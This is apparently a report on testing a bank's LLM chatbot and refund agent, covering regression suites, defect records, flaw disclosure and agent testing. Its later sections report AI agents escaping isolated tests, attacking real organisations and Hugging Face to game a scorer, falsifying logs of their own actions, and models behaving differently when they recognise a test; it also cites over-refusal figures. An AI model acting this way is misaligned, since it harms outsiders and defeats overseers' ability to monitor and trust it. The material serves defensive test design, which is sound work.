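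These counts probably include some noise. Some slices had only five tasks, and one extra failure was enough to count a slice as worse. Muse and colleagues formed the slices so that the old version passed or failed nearly all the tasks in each, and a slice with only passes has no room to improve. Still, the prompt result is a good reason not to assume that a small edit has a small effect. The bank should choose its own groups before the test, such as Polish questions or questions about blocked payments. If it checks 20 groups at the usual 5% level, about one will look different by chance.

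CASPER ranks slices in the order they should be tested. It runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version, then uses the results and the agent's logs to predict where the remaining failures are. It beat random order by 8% to 49% on a measure of how early the worse slices appeared in the ranking. These figures are for the best of 12 variants on each dataset, so a team that had to choose one variant in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

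Cost matters most for agents. Bhardwaj estimates that it takes about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point fall in the pass rate. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 a run, each regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Prices vary widely, though, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost only $227, or three cents each. The estimate of 100 runs is about right if the old version is known to pass 90% of the time and the new one passes 80%. If testers also have to measure the old version, they need about 220 runs of each version.

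Bhardwaj's experiments needed 78% fewer runs when testing stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough under a rule fixed in advance. Another method summarises each run's steps and tool use as a list of numbers and compares those lists between versions. It detected changes 86% of the time in a setting where pass or fail results detected none. But it can also flag an agent that reaches the same right answer by a different route, so someone still has to check whether the new behaviour is worse.

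Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, and they cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. The bank could do the same for small, frequent changes. It should still run the full suite on a new model, which may fail on questions that every earlier version found easy.

### How a suite loses its value

A regression suite gets less useful with age, partly because its test prompts can leak into a model's training data. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. But the bank also sends its private prompts to the supplier every time it runs the suite, so its contract should forbid the supplier from training on them.

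The bank's developers can make a test suite's scores misleading without cheating, simply by using it to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions of the instructions on the same 200 cases, and every version has a true pass rate of 90%. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. The developers will choose that version and report a four-point improvement, but its pass rate for customers will still be 90%.

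Testers can check for both problems by drawing new questions the same way they drew the old ones. If the chatbot passes 97% of the old suite and 91% of 500 new questions, the old suite is no longer a fair test.

Grading can change as well. If the bank replaces its LLM judge and the new one flags 6% of replies instead of 4%, the chatbot will seem to have become worse. The correct answers can also change. If the bank raises the transfer limit from £5,000 to £10,000, every stored answer that gives the old limit is wrong.

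Each remedy has a cost.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A private set that developers never see | Tuning to the test | Developers cannot learn from its failures, so they need a second, open suite |
| Replacing a quarter of the prompts every three months | Leakage, tuning and outdated questions | Staff must write and agree answers for 125 new prompts each time, and scores from different quarters are not comparable |
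| A pinned model | Changes on the supplier's timetable | The bank misses improvements, and the supplier will eventually retire the snapshot |
| A pinned judge and grading guide | Changes in grading | The judge keeps its known faults, and its supplier will retire it too |

Abraham and Bucknall also recommend rotating test sets and private questions, but expect them only to reduce tuning. The loss of comparability matters less if testers run the old and new versions side by side on the current set, which the paired test already requires.

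When a judge has to change, the bank can check the new one against its golden dataset. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a fixed set whenever a grading model's supplier, version, numerical precision or settings change.

Suites also grow, as with the golden dataset that Applause reuses for regression testing, which has difficult cases added over time. A suite full of past failures becomes harder than the questions customers normally ask, so its pass rate is useful for comparing versions but should not be reported as the pass rate customers experience.

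### Monitoring after release

Ma and colleagues point out that teams often don't discover that a model has become worse until weeks or months after release. Ordinary monitoring checks for crashes and slow responses, so it misses a reply that arrives on time but gives the wrong transfer limit.

The easiest signals to collect are indirect. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists reply length, similarity to earlier replies, task-specific quality measures and customer satisfaction. Any of these can change for harmless reasons. For example, replies may get shorter because customers are asking simpler questions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests adding canary cases, which are fixed prompts chosen to reveal a change in characteristic behaviour. The bank could run 50 of them every night.

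A more sensitive method uses the model's probabilities instead of its text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token of output many times and compare the average log probabilities over time. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This works only if the supplier provides those probabilities. It also cannot show whether the change did harm, so testers should run the regression suite after an alert.

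Staff still need to read real conversations. Suppose they grade 50 randomly chosen replies a day, which takes under two hours, and the failure rate jumps from 1% to 5%. They will see two or three failures a day instead of one every two days. On the first day, that could easily be bad luck. After a week, they will have about 17 failures instead of the expected three or four, and the change will be obvious. By then, at 10,000 questions a day, customers will have received about 2,800 extra bad answers. Complaints may reveal the problem sooner, and Huo and colleagues advise matching each one with the full record of what the system did.

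### Which changes need a retest

Abraham and Bucknall propose that suppliers would fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in capability or refusals, update its documentation after measurable drift, and disclose any change to a component such as a filter. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. For organisations that use models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes the simpler rule of rerunning a frozen test suite whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a major part of the documents changes.

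The bank can save some work by matching the retest to the change. In the table below, a full retest means the whole test plan, including red teaming, and a paired comparison with the old version. A partial retest covers the risks the change is likely to affect, plus about 50 other prompts chosen at random in case the change affects more than expected.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model or snapshot | Full |
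| New language, group of customers or power to act, such as making transfers | Full, with new test cases |
| Any edit to the standing instructions | Partial, but with all 500 regression prompts |
| New search method or ranking | Partial: factual questions and checks on which pages the search returns |
| New filter, or a new setting for an old one | Partial: stored attacks, and proper questions that the filter might block |
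| Updated policy document | Partial: correct the stored answers first, then test questions on that subject |
| Change to the link to account records | The link's ordinary regression suite, and a partial retest of replies that use balances |
| New colours or layout in the chat window | Ordinary software checks, then monitoring alone |
| No known change | Monitoring alone |
| Unexplained alert from monitoring | All 500 regression prompts, then a full retest if the chatbot is worse |

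If several changes are due at once, testers should try them one at a time where they can, so they know which one to reverse if a test fails. The bank should keep the old configuration ready until the new one has passed, and confirm that the supplier will still serve the old snapshot in case the bank needs to go back to it.

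## Recording, ranking and fixing defects

After testing the chatbot, someone has to turn its bad replies into tasks for the people who can fix them. When the transfer form has a defect, the tester fills in a defect record. The same record works for the chatbot, but it needs more detail in some fields and a few new fields.

### The record, field by field

Besides the fields in the transfer form's record, ISTQB lists an identifier, a title, the date, the author and a priority. Severity is how much damage the defect does, and priority is how soon to fix it. Teams usually add an owner, who has to deal with the defect.

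Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that they sent money to the wrong account. The bank's policy is to ask the receiving bank to return the money, without guaranteeing that the customer will get it back. In some runs, the chatbot's reply instead contains a made-up promise of a full refund.

| Field | Transfer form | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Form rejects £5,000.00 | Chatbot promises refunds for mistaken transfers |
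| Steps to reproduce | Enter 5,000 with £6,000 in the account | Replay the saved conversation, which ends "typed the wrong account number, do I get my money back?" |
| Version and environment | Form version, test server | Model snapshot, prompt version, policy documents, temperature and other settings, hosting service |
| Expected result | Form accepts the transfer | Any reply that offers to contact the other bank and promises no refund |
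| Actual result | Form rejects it as too large | "We refund mistaken transfers in full if you tell us within 14 days" |
| Runs and failure rate | Not needed | 9 of 50 runs (18%) |
| Grader's reasoning | Not needed | The policy offers only an attempt at recovery, and no document mentions 14 days |
| Severity | Medium | High, because the customer may stop trying to get the money back |
| Owner | The form's developer | The chatbot's manager, until someone finds the cause |
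| Status | Open | Open |

The failure rate matters because a developer who tries the conversation once has an 82% chance of getting a good reply, and may then reject the record as impossible to reproduce. Reproducing defects is hard even in ordinary software. In Applause's *2025 State of Digital Quality Report* (2025), a survey of more than 2,100 development and testing professionals, 84% found it challenging with the test data they had.

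The record should include the whole conversation because earlier messages are part of the prompt. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found that some agent bugs are hard to reproduce because they depend on a long context and a particular sequence of model behaviours. Testers should also save the passages the search returned. If they remove a customer's personal details before sharing the record, they should replay the edited version to check that it still triggers the failure.

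The record should also name the hosting service and the time, because replies can vary with the software that serves the model. Of the 102 bugs with unexpected text in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), 17 were of this kind.

The grader's reasoning lets other people dispute the grade. ISTQB warns that a logged anomaly may be a false alarm or a request for a change. With a chatbot, a false alarm is often a grading mistake, and a change request often means the bank never decided its policy. If the bank has no policy on mistaken transfers, the record should go to whoever sets that policy before it goes to a developer.

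Testers may also want a field for the suspected cause. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found that AI agents were most likely to fix ordinary software bugs when the report included a hint about the solution, and that they succeeded less often with longer reports. These are only correlations, and a wrong guess about why a chatbot failed could waste days, so testers should record the guess separately from what they saw.

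### From forty bad replies to two defects

Testers should not record 40 bad chatbot replies about refunds as 40 separate defects. TMAP's *Finding a defect*, a guide for testers, recommends trying to generalise a defect and comparing it with others before writing the report. These steps take up much of the work when testing a chatbot.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated the grouping of failures. A language model read each failed answer, alongside correct answers where it had them, and wrote a short label for the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from it. The model then sorted the labels into categories, which it refined in batches. It sorted about 7,000 failures from 83 models into 17 categories, including missing required elements, factual errors and inappropriate refusals.

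Categories this broad are useful for comparing models but too coarse for a defect log, because nobody can fix a "factual error" without knowing its cause. The bank needs to group failures that share a cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failures by how the model fails as well as by subject, and pairs some failures with the most similar question that the model answered correctly.

Suppose that in 25 of the 40 conversations the search found no page on mistaken transfers and the model made up an answer. In the other 15, the search returned an old leaflet that promised refunds. Every customer asked about the same thing, but these are two defects, probably with different owners. If the model also invented a deadline for closing an account when the search found no page on that, it may be the same defect as in the 25. A similar question that gets a good answer helps to confirm the cause. If "I sent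 money to the wrong person" brings up the right page and a good reply, the testers should look at the search first.

The grouping is a hypothesis until someone tries a fix. If the fix corrects only half the replies in a group, the testers should split the group. A buyer shouldn't judge a firm by how many defects it reports, since the same 40 replies could be recorded as two defects or 12.

### Ranking by harm, frequency and ease

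Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The scale scores each jailbreak on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers may raise the level afterwards but not lower it.

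Most of the bank's defects don't involve hacking, but the bank can still use the steep steps and the separate score for ease. In the table below, a harm of 1 is an annoyance, 10 a wasted journey, 100 a probable loss of money and 1,000 the exposure of someone's data. The 18% failure rate is for one phrasing, so the table uses an assumed rate of 12% across all the ways customers ask about mistaken transfers. At 50 such questions a day, that is six false promises.

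| Defect | Harm | Cases a day | Harm × cases | Effort to cause it on purpose | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an upload exposes another customer's balance | 1,000 | None seen | 0 | An hour | 1 |
| Promises refunds for mistaken transfers | 100 | 6 | 600 | One message | 2 |
| Gives the wrong branch hours | 10 | 20 | 200 | No reason to try | 3 |
| Refuses to give savings rates | 1 | 120 | 120 | No reason to try | 4 |

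Multiplying harm by frequency would put the data leak last, because ordinary customers never trigger it. The bank therefore needs a second rule that puts any defect with a harm of 1,000 at the top if an attacker could trigger it in a day's work. The refund promise is also easy to exploit, since a customer could save the reply and demand the money.

The harm scores are judgements, so it is worth checking whether different scores would change the order. If a wasted journey scored 5 instead of 10, the last two defects would swap places, but the refund promise would stay above both. A defect's severity can also change while the chatbot stays the same. For example, if the bank later lets the chatbot pay refunds itself, an invented policy will cost the bank money immediately.

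### Why a fix is seldom local

The chatbot has no line of code for refunds that a developer could correct. Its instructions, filters and model weights affect replies on every subject, so changing any of them can cause new failures elsewhere.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that errors fall into a small number of recurring clusters and that each can be fixed with one targeted change. For example, giving a model a program to do its arithmetic removes many calculation mistakes at once. The argument depends on the paper's own modelling assumptions, and even if it is right, a change that fixes one cluster can still cause failures in another.

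*Correcting the documents* is usually the narrowest fix. The bank can delete the old leaflet and write a page on mistaken transfers. The new page may then turn up in searches about transfer limits and push out the page that customers need, but the bank will be able to see in the logs when that happens.

*Changing the prompt* is quick, but its effects are harder to predict. An instruction never to promise refunds could stop the chatbot from telling fraud victims about money the bank owes them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts. The model failed to answer 8% of them with no defenses and 39% with a prompt that primed it to refuse. That prompt was much broader than a rule about refunds, so the bank should expect a smaller effect, but it still needs to measure it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the same defensive prompt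 could cause very different amounts of refusal in different models. Developers can also fix a prompt in one file and forget the copy in another, a defect described in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025). The bank's chatbot could then be fixed on its website but not in its phone app.

*Adding a filter* leaves the model unchanged but blocks some legitimate questions. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a guard model raised false refusals to 26% on a test set harder than ordinary traffic. The filters in *PGuard* (2026) blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real use, which would be roughly 370 to 500 a day at the bank's volume. A general safety filter also probably wouldn't catch an invented refund policy, so the bank would do better with a narrow check that holds back any reply promising a refund and passes the customer to a person.

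After adding a filter, testers should record whether the filter or the model refused each request. On one set of difficult harmless prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Rewriting the model's instructions to make it more helpful would not have prevented the filter's refusals, which were almost three-quarters of the total.

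*Retraining the model* affects the widest range of behaviour. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. Safety training is a likely cause of these refusals, but comparing models can't prove it. Direct edits to a model's weights can do worse damage. When *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) applied several edits in a row to coding models, most methods failed almost completely on the tasks they were meant to fix and also made the models worse at unrelated ones. These edits are cruder than ordinary retraining, but the results are a good reason not to expect a quick fix from changing the model itself.

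### When to close a defect

A clean rerun is enough to close the transfer form's defect. For the refund defect, the bank should agree on a maximum failure rate in advance and test the fix on phrasings the developers haven't seen. If the limit is 1%, 300 varied messages with no failures would be enough, and grading them would take about ten hours. For a minor defect, the bank might accept a 5% limit, which requires about 60 messages with no failures.

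The fix must also do no harm elsewhere. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks edits to a model at three distances, and the bank can copy the pattern:

1. Questions to which a refund is the right answer, such as a card payment taken twice.
2. A random sample of ordinary questions.
3. The full regression suite, compared with the old version.

People or a tested judge should grade the first group, because searching for refusal phrases is unreliable. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but proper grading put it at 20.9%. The search overcounted because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered.

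Ten fixes that each lower the chatbot's score by half a percentage point might all pass, but together they would lower it by five points. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the last one released to customers as well as with the one before the latest fix.

The tester closes a defect only for the version tested. The failing conversations go into the regression suite, and the tester reopens the record if the invented refunds reappear in a new model snapshot. If no fix meets the limit, the bank can send every question about mistaken transfers to a person and mark the defect as deferred.

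### When the fault is in a rented model

Testers can check whether the model is at fault by taking the full prompt from the log and sending it to the model without going through the chatbot. If the prompt contains the right policy page and the model still invents a refund, the fault is in the layer that Ma and colleagues call the core. If the page is missing, the bank should fix its search before reporting the problem to anyone else.

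The testing firm reports defects to its client, the bank. The bank then reports them to its supplier, the company that sells it access to the model, which may be a cloud provider instead of the model's developer. The bank should keep its own record of each defect open until its customers are safe, whatever the supplier does, and link that record to the supplier's. The bank's contract with the supplier should name a contact, set a time limit for replies, and let the testing firm talk to the supplier directly.

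*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers say they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was to fix a flaw. Most of the reporting forms in the study asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. The bank should send all four details, along with the prompt, settings and failure rate.

A report that a chatbot invented a refund policy will probably go through ordinary customer support, because many public reporting schemes are for security problems. But the developer's security team needs to know if hidden text in an invoice can take control of the chatbot, because the same attack may work against other companies that use the model.

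### What AI flaw reporting borrows from software security

Security researchers have spent about 30 years developing coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes how the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it only after the vendor has had time to fix it. A public catalogue gives each vulnerability a number, and a common scale rates its severity. If a vulnerability affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. The paper proposes a similar process for AI that covers all kinds of flaws.

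Existing reporting channels are patchy. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For the most dangerous subjects, both companies required researchers to sign confidentiality agreements and graded the reports themselves. Anthropic also had an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that required no such agreement. Barton-Cooper sent a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

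Researchers have proposed several ways to connect these channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected developer and set a date for publication. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that developers and agencies subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Longpre and colleagues built a working form, also called FLARE-AI, that has six required questions and prepares one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that the form was a demonstration at its release in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. There is no evidence yet that it speeds up repairs.

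On 18 June 2026, three members of the U.S. Congress introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme. The office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, the bill's lead sponsor, compares the programme to the vulnerability database that NIST already runs for software.

Model flaws differ from software defects in several ways. A vulnerable program usually has a definite fault that a patch removes, while a model may give the bad reply in 18% of runs before a change and 2% afterwards, and someone has to decide whether that counts as fixed. Longpre and colleagues add that outsiders often can't see which version of a hosted model they used, and may not be able to reproduce the flaw once the developer has changed something. Whether a reply is a flaw can also depend on the application, since a made-up refund policy is harmless in a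 short story but expensive for a bank.

Repair times are also disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers jailbreaks unsuited to disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work, but they argue that developers can block some entire classes of attack after seeing a few examples. Software vendors can usually publish a patch and leave customers to install it, whereas a change to a hosted model may affect every customer at once. A repair prompted by another company's report could therefore make the bank's chatbot refuse questions it answered properly the day before.

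## Testing agents that act and may notice the test

So far, the bank's chatbot has only answered questions. If the bank lets it refund fees, it becomes an agent, and a mistake can move money before anyone reads the conversation. Testers then have to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They also have to consider whether it would do the same outside a test, because some advanced models can detect when they are being tested.

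### A correct message after a wrong refund

Emma notices that her bank charged her twice for a £30 replacement card. The bank's policy lets the agent refund a duplicate fee of up to £100, provided it first checks that nobody has already refunded the fee. Staff must approve larger refunds. The agent finds the two charges, checks for earlier refunds, sends £30 to Emma's account and replies, "I've refunded the extra £30 fee."

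Now suppose the payment system is slow. The agent sends the refund, gets no confirmation and sends it again. Both payments go through, so Emma receives £60. The agent's reply is still the same, so a grader who reads only the conversation will pass the agent.

| What to check | Test for Emma's refund | What the reply could hide |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Her balance is £30 higher, with one refund on record | The agent paid twice |
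| Path | The agent looked for earlier refunds before paying | It skipped the check, and by luck there were none |
| Tool calls | Every request has the right account, amount and reason | It paid another customer first, then reversed the payment |
| Permissions | The payment system rejects a £150 refund that staff have not approved | The agent could have paid any amount |
| Side effects | The agent opened no other account, changed no other record and sent no other message | It also changed Emma's address |

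The end state is the easiest to check because it has a right answer. Testers can copy the test database before and after the run and compare the copies, much as they checked the transfer form by subtraction. Huo and colleagues note that two recent benchmarks, τ-bench and OSWorld, judge agents by the system's resulting state instead of the final output alone.

The path is harder to test, because the agent could reasonably look up the charges before the refunds or after them. A test that requires one exact sequence will fail good runs. It is better to require only what the policy requires, which here is a check for earlier refunds sometime before the payment.

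As with the link to account records, testers should check permissions on the payment system itself, as ordinary software.

### How errors add up over many steps

An agent may need only five steps to issue a refund, but could need 20 to handle a disputed card payment. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the agent will get all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 200 disputes a day, about 36 would contain at least one error.

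| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

For 99% of 20-step jobs to go through without an error, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

Real steps are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors would complete about 90% of the 20-step jobs. Errors also cluster. If most of them occur in jobs that involve foreign currency, the other jobs will succeed much more often than the table's figures. Testers should therefore measure success on whole jobs and use single-step results to find where the failures start.

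### Oracles, coverage and replay

Huo and colleagues argue that testers should work from an agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and their results. Many failures are visible only there. Commercial tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse already record trajectories, but developers who inspect these records while fixing a fault rarely turn what they find into automated tests. The bank's testers could do so for Emma's case with one rule that no run may contain two refunds for the same fee.

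There is no accepted measure of coverage for agents. Huo and colleagues suggest counting the patterns of tool use, the states of the agent's memory, and the side effects that a set of tests exercises. For the refund agent, good first tests would cover a fee that staff have already refunded, a customer with two accounts, a refund just over £100, and a payment system that is slow or unavailable.

Testers easily forget the last of these. In open-source agent projects, only about 7% to 8% of tests concern matters such as security, speed and recovery from faults, and most of those concern security. The agent paid Emma twice because of a missing confirmation, so tests in which every tool works would miss the defect. Testers have to cause such faults on purpose, a technique called fault injection.

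Replay means running a failed case again with the tools' recorded responses. It works well as long as the agent makes the same requests. If a new version makes a request the old one did not, the recording contains no response, and testers need a simulated payment system that can respond to requests in any order. The simulation should also copy the written description of each tool, because the agent uses it to decide what to do.

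Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not reveal why it failed. A wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and Huo and colleagues report that the best models are still poor at identifying the step responsible. Buyers have reason to be cautious about any product that promises to identify that step automatically.

TestMu AI sells a service called Agent Assurance that checks for real effects, which is the right approach for Emma's refund. Applause also tests agents commercially. A buyer can ask either company for a sample report on an agent that changes records, and check whether the report includes the records from before and after the change.

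### When a model recognises the test

The failure rates in earlier sections apply to real use only if a system behaves the same in a test as it does with customers. The transfer form does, because it cannot tell the two apart. A model may recognize a test from the customer's name, the amounts or the wording of the task.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which were which. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on chats.

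Recognising a test matters to the tester only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

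Those models are now old, and neither study tested customer service agents, so the bank can't use the figures to predict how its own agent will behave. But a clean result is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose the refund agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 1%. If it recognised 240 of the runs as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 60 are informative, and the bound rises to 5%. If it recognised all 300, the result is no evidence of how it treats customers, and running 3,000 more tests of the same kind would not help.

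#### When a model wrongly believes it is in a test

A model can behave worse when it mistakes real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The prompt said they had no internet access, but they did, and in six runs they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

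Three models were involved, and each responded differently to signs that the targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
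- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. With so few runs, on three different tasks, the results are weak evidence that newer models are safer. They much more strongly support the conclusion that a model's behaviour depends on how it interprets its surroundings, and that it can misinterpret them.

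The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work, with ordinary names, untidy account histories and amounts like £27.40. If the supplier provides the model's reasoning, testers can search it for remarks about being tested, though finding none doesn't show that the model failed to notice. The best check is a limited release, in which the bank could let the agent refund real customers up to £30, have staff review every payment, and compare the failure rate with the one from the test. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test, whether the agent had recognised it or real customers had asked different questions.

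### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone in isolated environments, but many of them got out, found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,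 which was already on public sale.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and they tried to learn from Hugging Face's systems how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Many had already found a way to produce the expected answer, but expected the scorer to check how they had got it too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the effort gained them nothing, because the scorer made no such check.

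OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. An agent that loses marks whenever it gives up has a reason to look for a way round the rules. The test plan should therefore include cases where a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, with a clear refusal as the expected result.

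The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries. Those they found were small trials that were easy to spot, but the researchers could not exclude subtler ones. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people, and they acknowledged that one of the models under investigation might have misled them. This is one more reason to choose an LLM judge from a different model family than the agent, and to have people check a sample.

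The investigation covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all its data came from the final week. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or repairs, so it is not evidence that either is adequate.

### What a contractor's test environment needs

OpenAI ran its test on its own computers. The environment in Anthropic's incidents belonged to Irregular, an outside testing partner, so that case is closer to what a testing firm and its client would face. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew that the machines were connected to the internet until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in July, about three months after the earliest incident.

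#### Isolation

Before each series of tests, the firm should try to reach the internet from every machine the agent can use and record the result. The Claude runs showed that an instruction in the prompt is no substitute for this check. The contract should name the person who makes it, because each company may assume that the other has done it.

Realistic tests make isolation more important. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company with a website. A tester could avoid such a match by using an obviously invented web address, but the model might then recognise the test. It is safer to keep the realistic name and block every route out of the test environment.

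#### Monitoring

Someone has to read the logs while the agents are running. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They let the tests resume, and the security alert that exposed the agents' activity came only on 19 July. The firm should store its logs where the agent cannot reach them, and agree with the client on who will be told about anything strange.

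OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors watch the most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a useful figure for anyone pricing a similar test.

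#### Authority to stop a run

The tester on duty and the client should each be able to stop everything without asking the other. They also need to test the kill switch. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another research model got out of a restricted environment on 20 September and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. By November, OpenAI had a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

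Payments the refund agent has already requested may still be in a queue when the model is stopped, so the switch should also cancel the agent's access to the payment system and hold any unsent payments.

#### Liability

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and calls its conduct a public nuisance under state law. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

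The suit is against a developer that ran its own test, so even a judgment may not settle who pays when a contractor's environment fails. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, but that describes how it reviews incidents and doesn't divide the legal costs. A testing firm and its client should settle in the contract:

- who configures the network and who checks it
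- who tells an affected outsider, and how soon
- who pays for damage to outsiders, and whose insurance covers it
- which systems the agent may attack, since the client can give permission only for its own.

An outsider who suffers damage is not a party to that contract and may still sue either company.

### Precautions for an ordinary agent

The bank's refund agent does not need all of this. It would run on a released model with its safeguards on, handle one customer at a time and have a few narrow tools. The OpenAI agents had a hacking task, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, enough computing budget to run for days. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was among them, so using a released model is not a sufficient precaution, but the conditions were very different from those at a bank's help desk.

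| | Refund agent | Frontier model in a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely harm | Wrong payments, leaked customer data, obedience to hidden instructions | Attacks on the tester's own network or on outsiders |
| Isolation | Invented accounts, a payment system that cannot move real money, and no outgoing messages | No route to the internet, and no shared service through which agents could communicate |
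| Monitoring | Automatic checks on every payment, and a daily sample read by staff | Continuous monitoring, with someone on duty who can respond |
| Recognition of the test | Realistic cases, then a limited release | A central doubt about any clean result |

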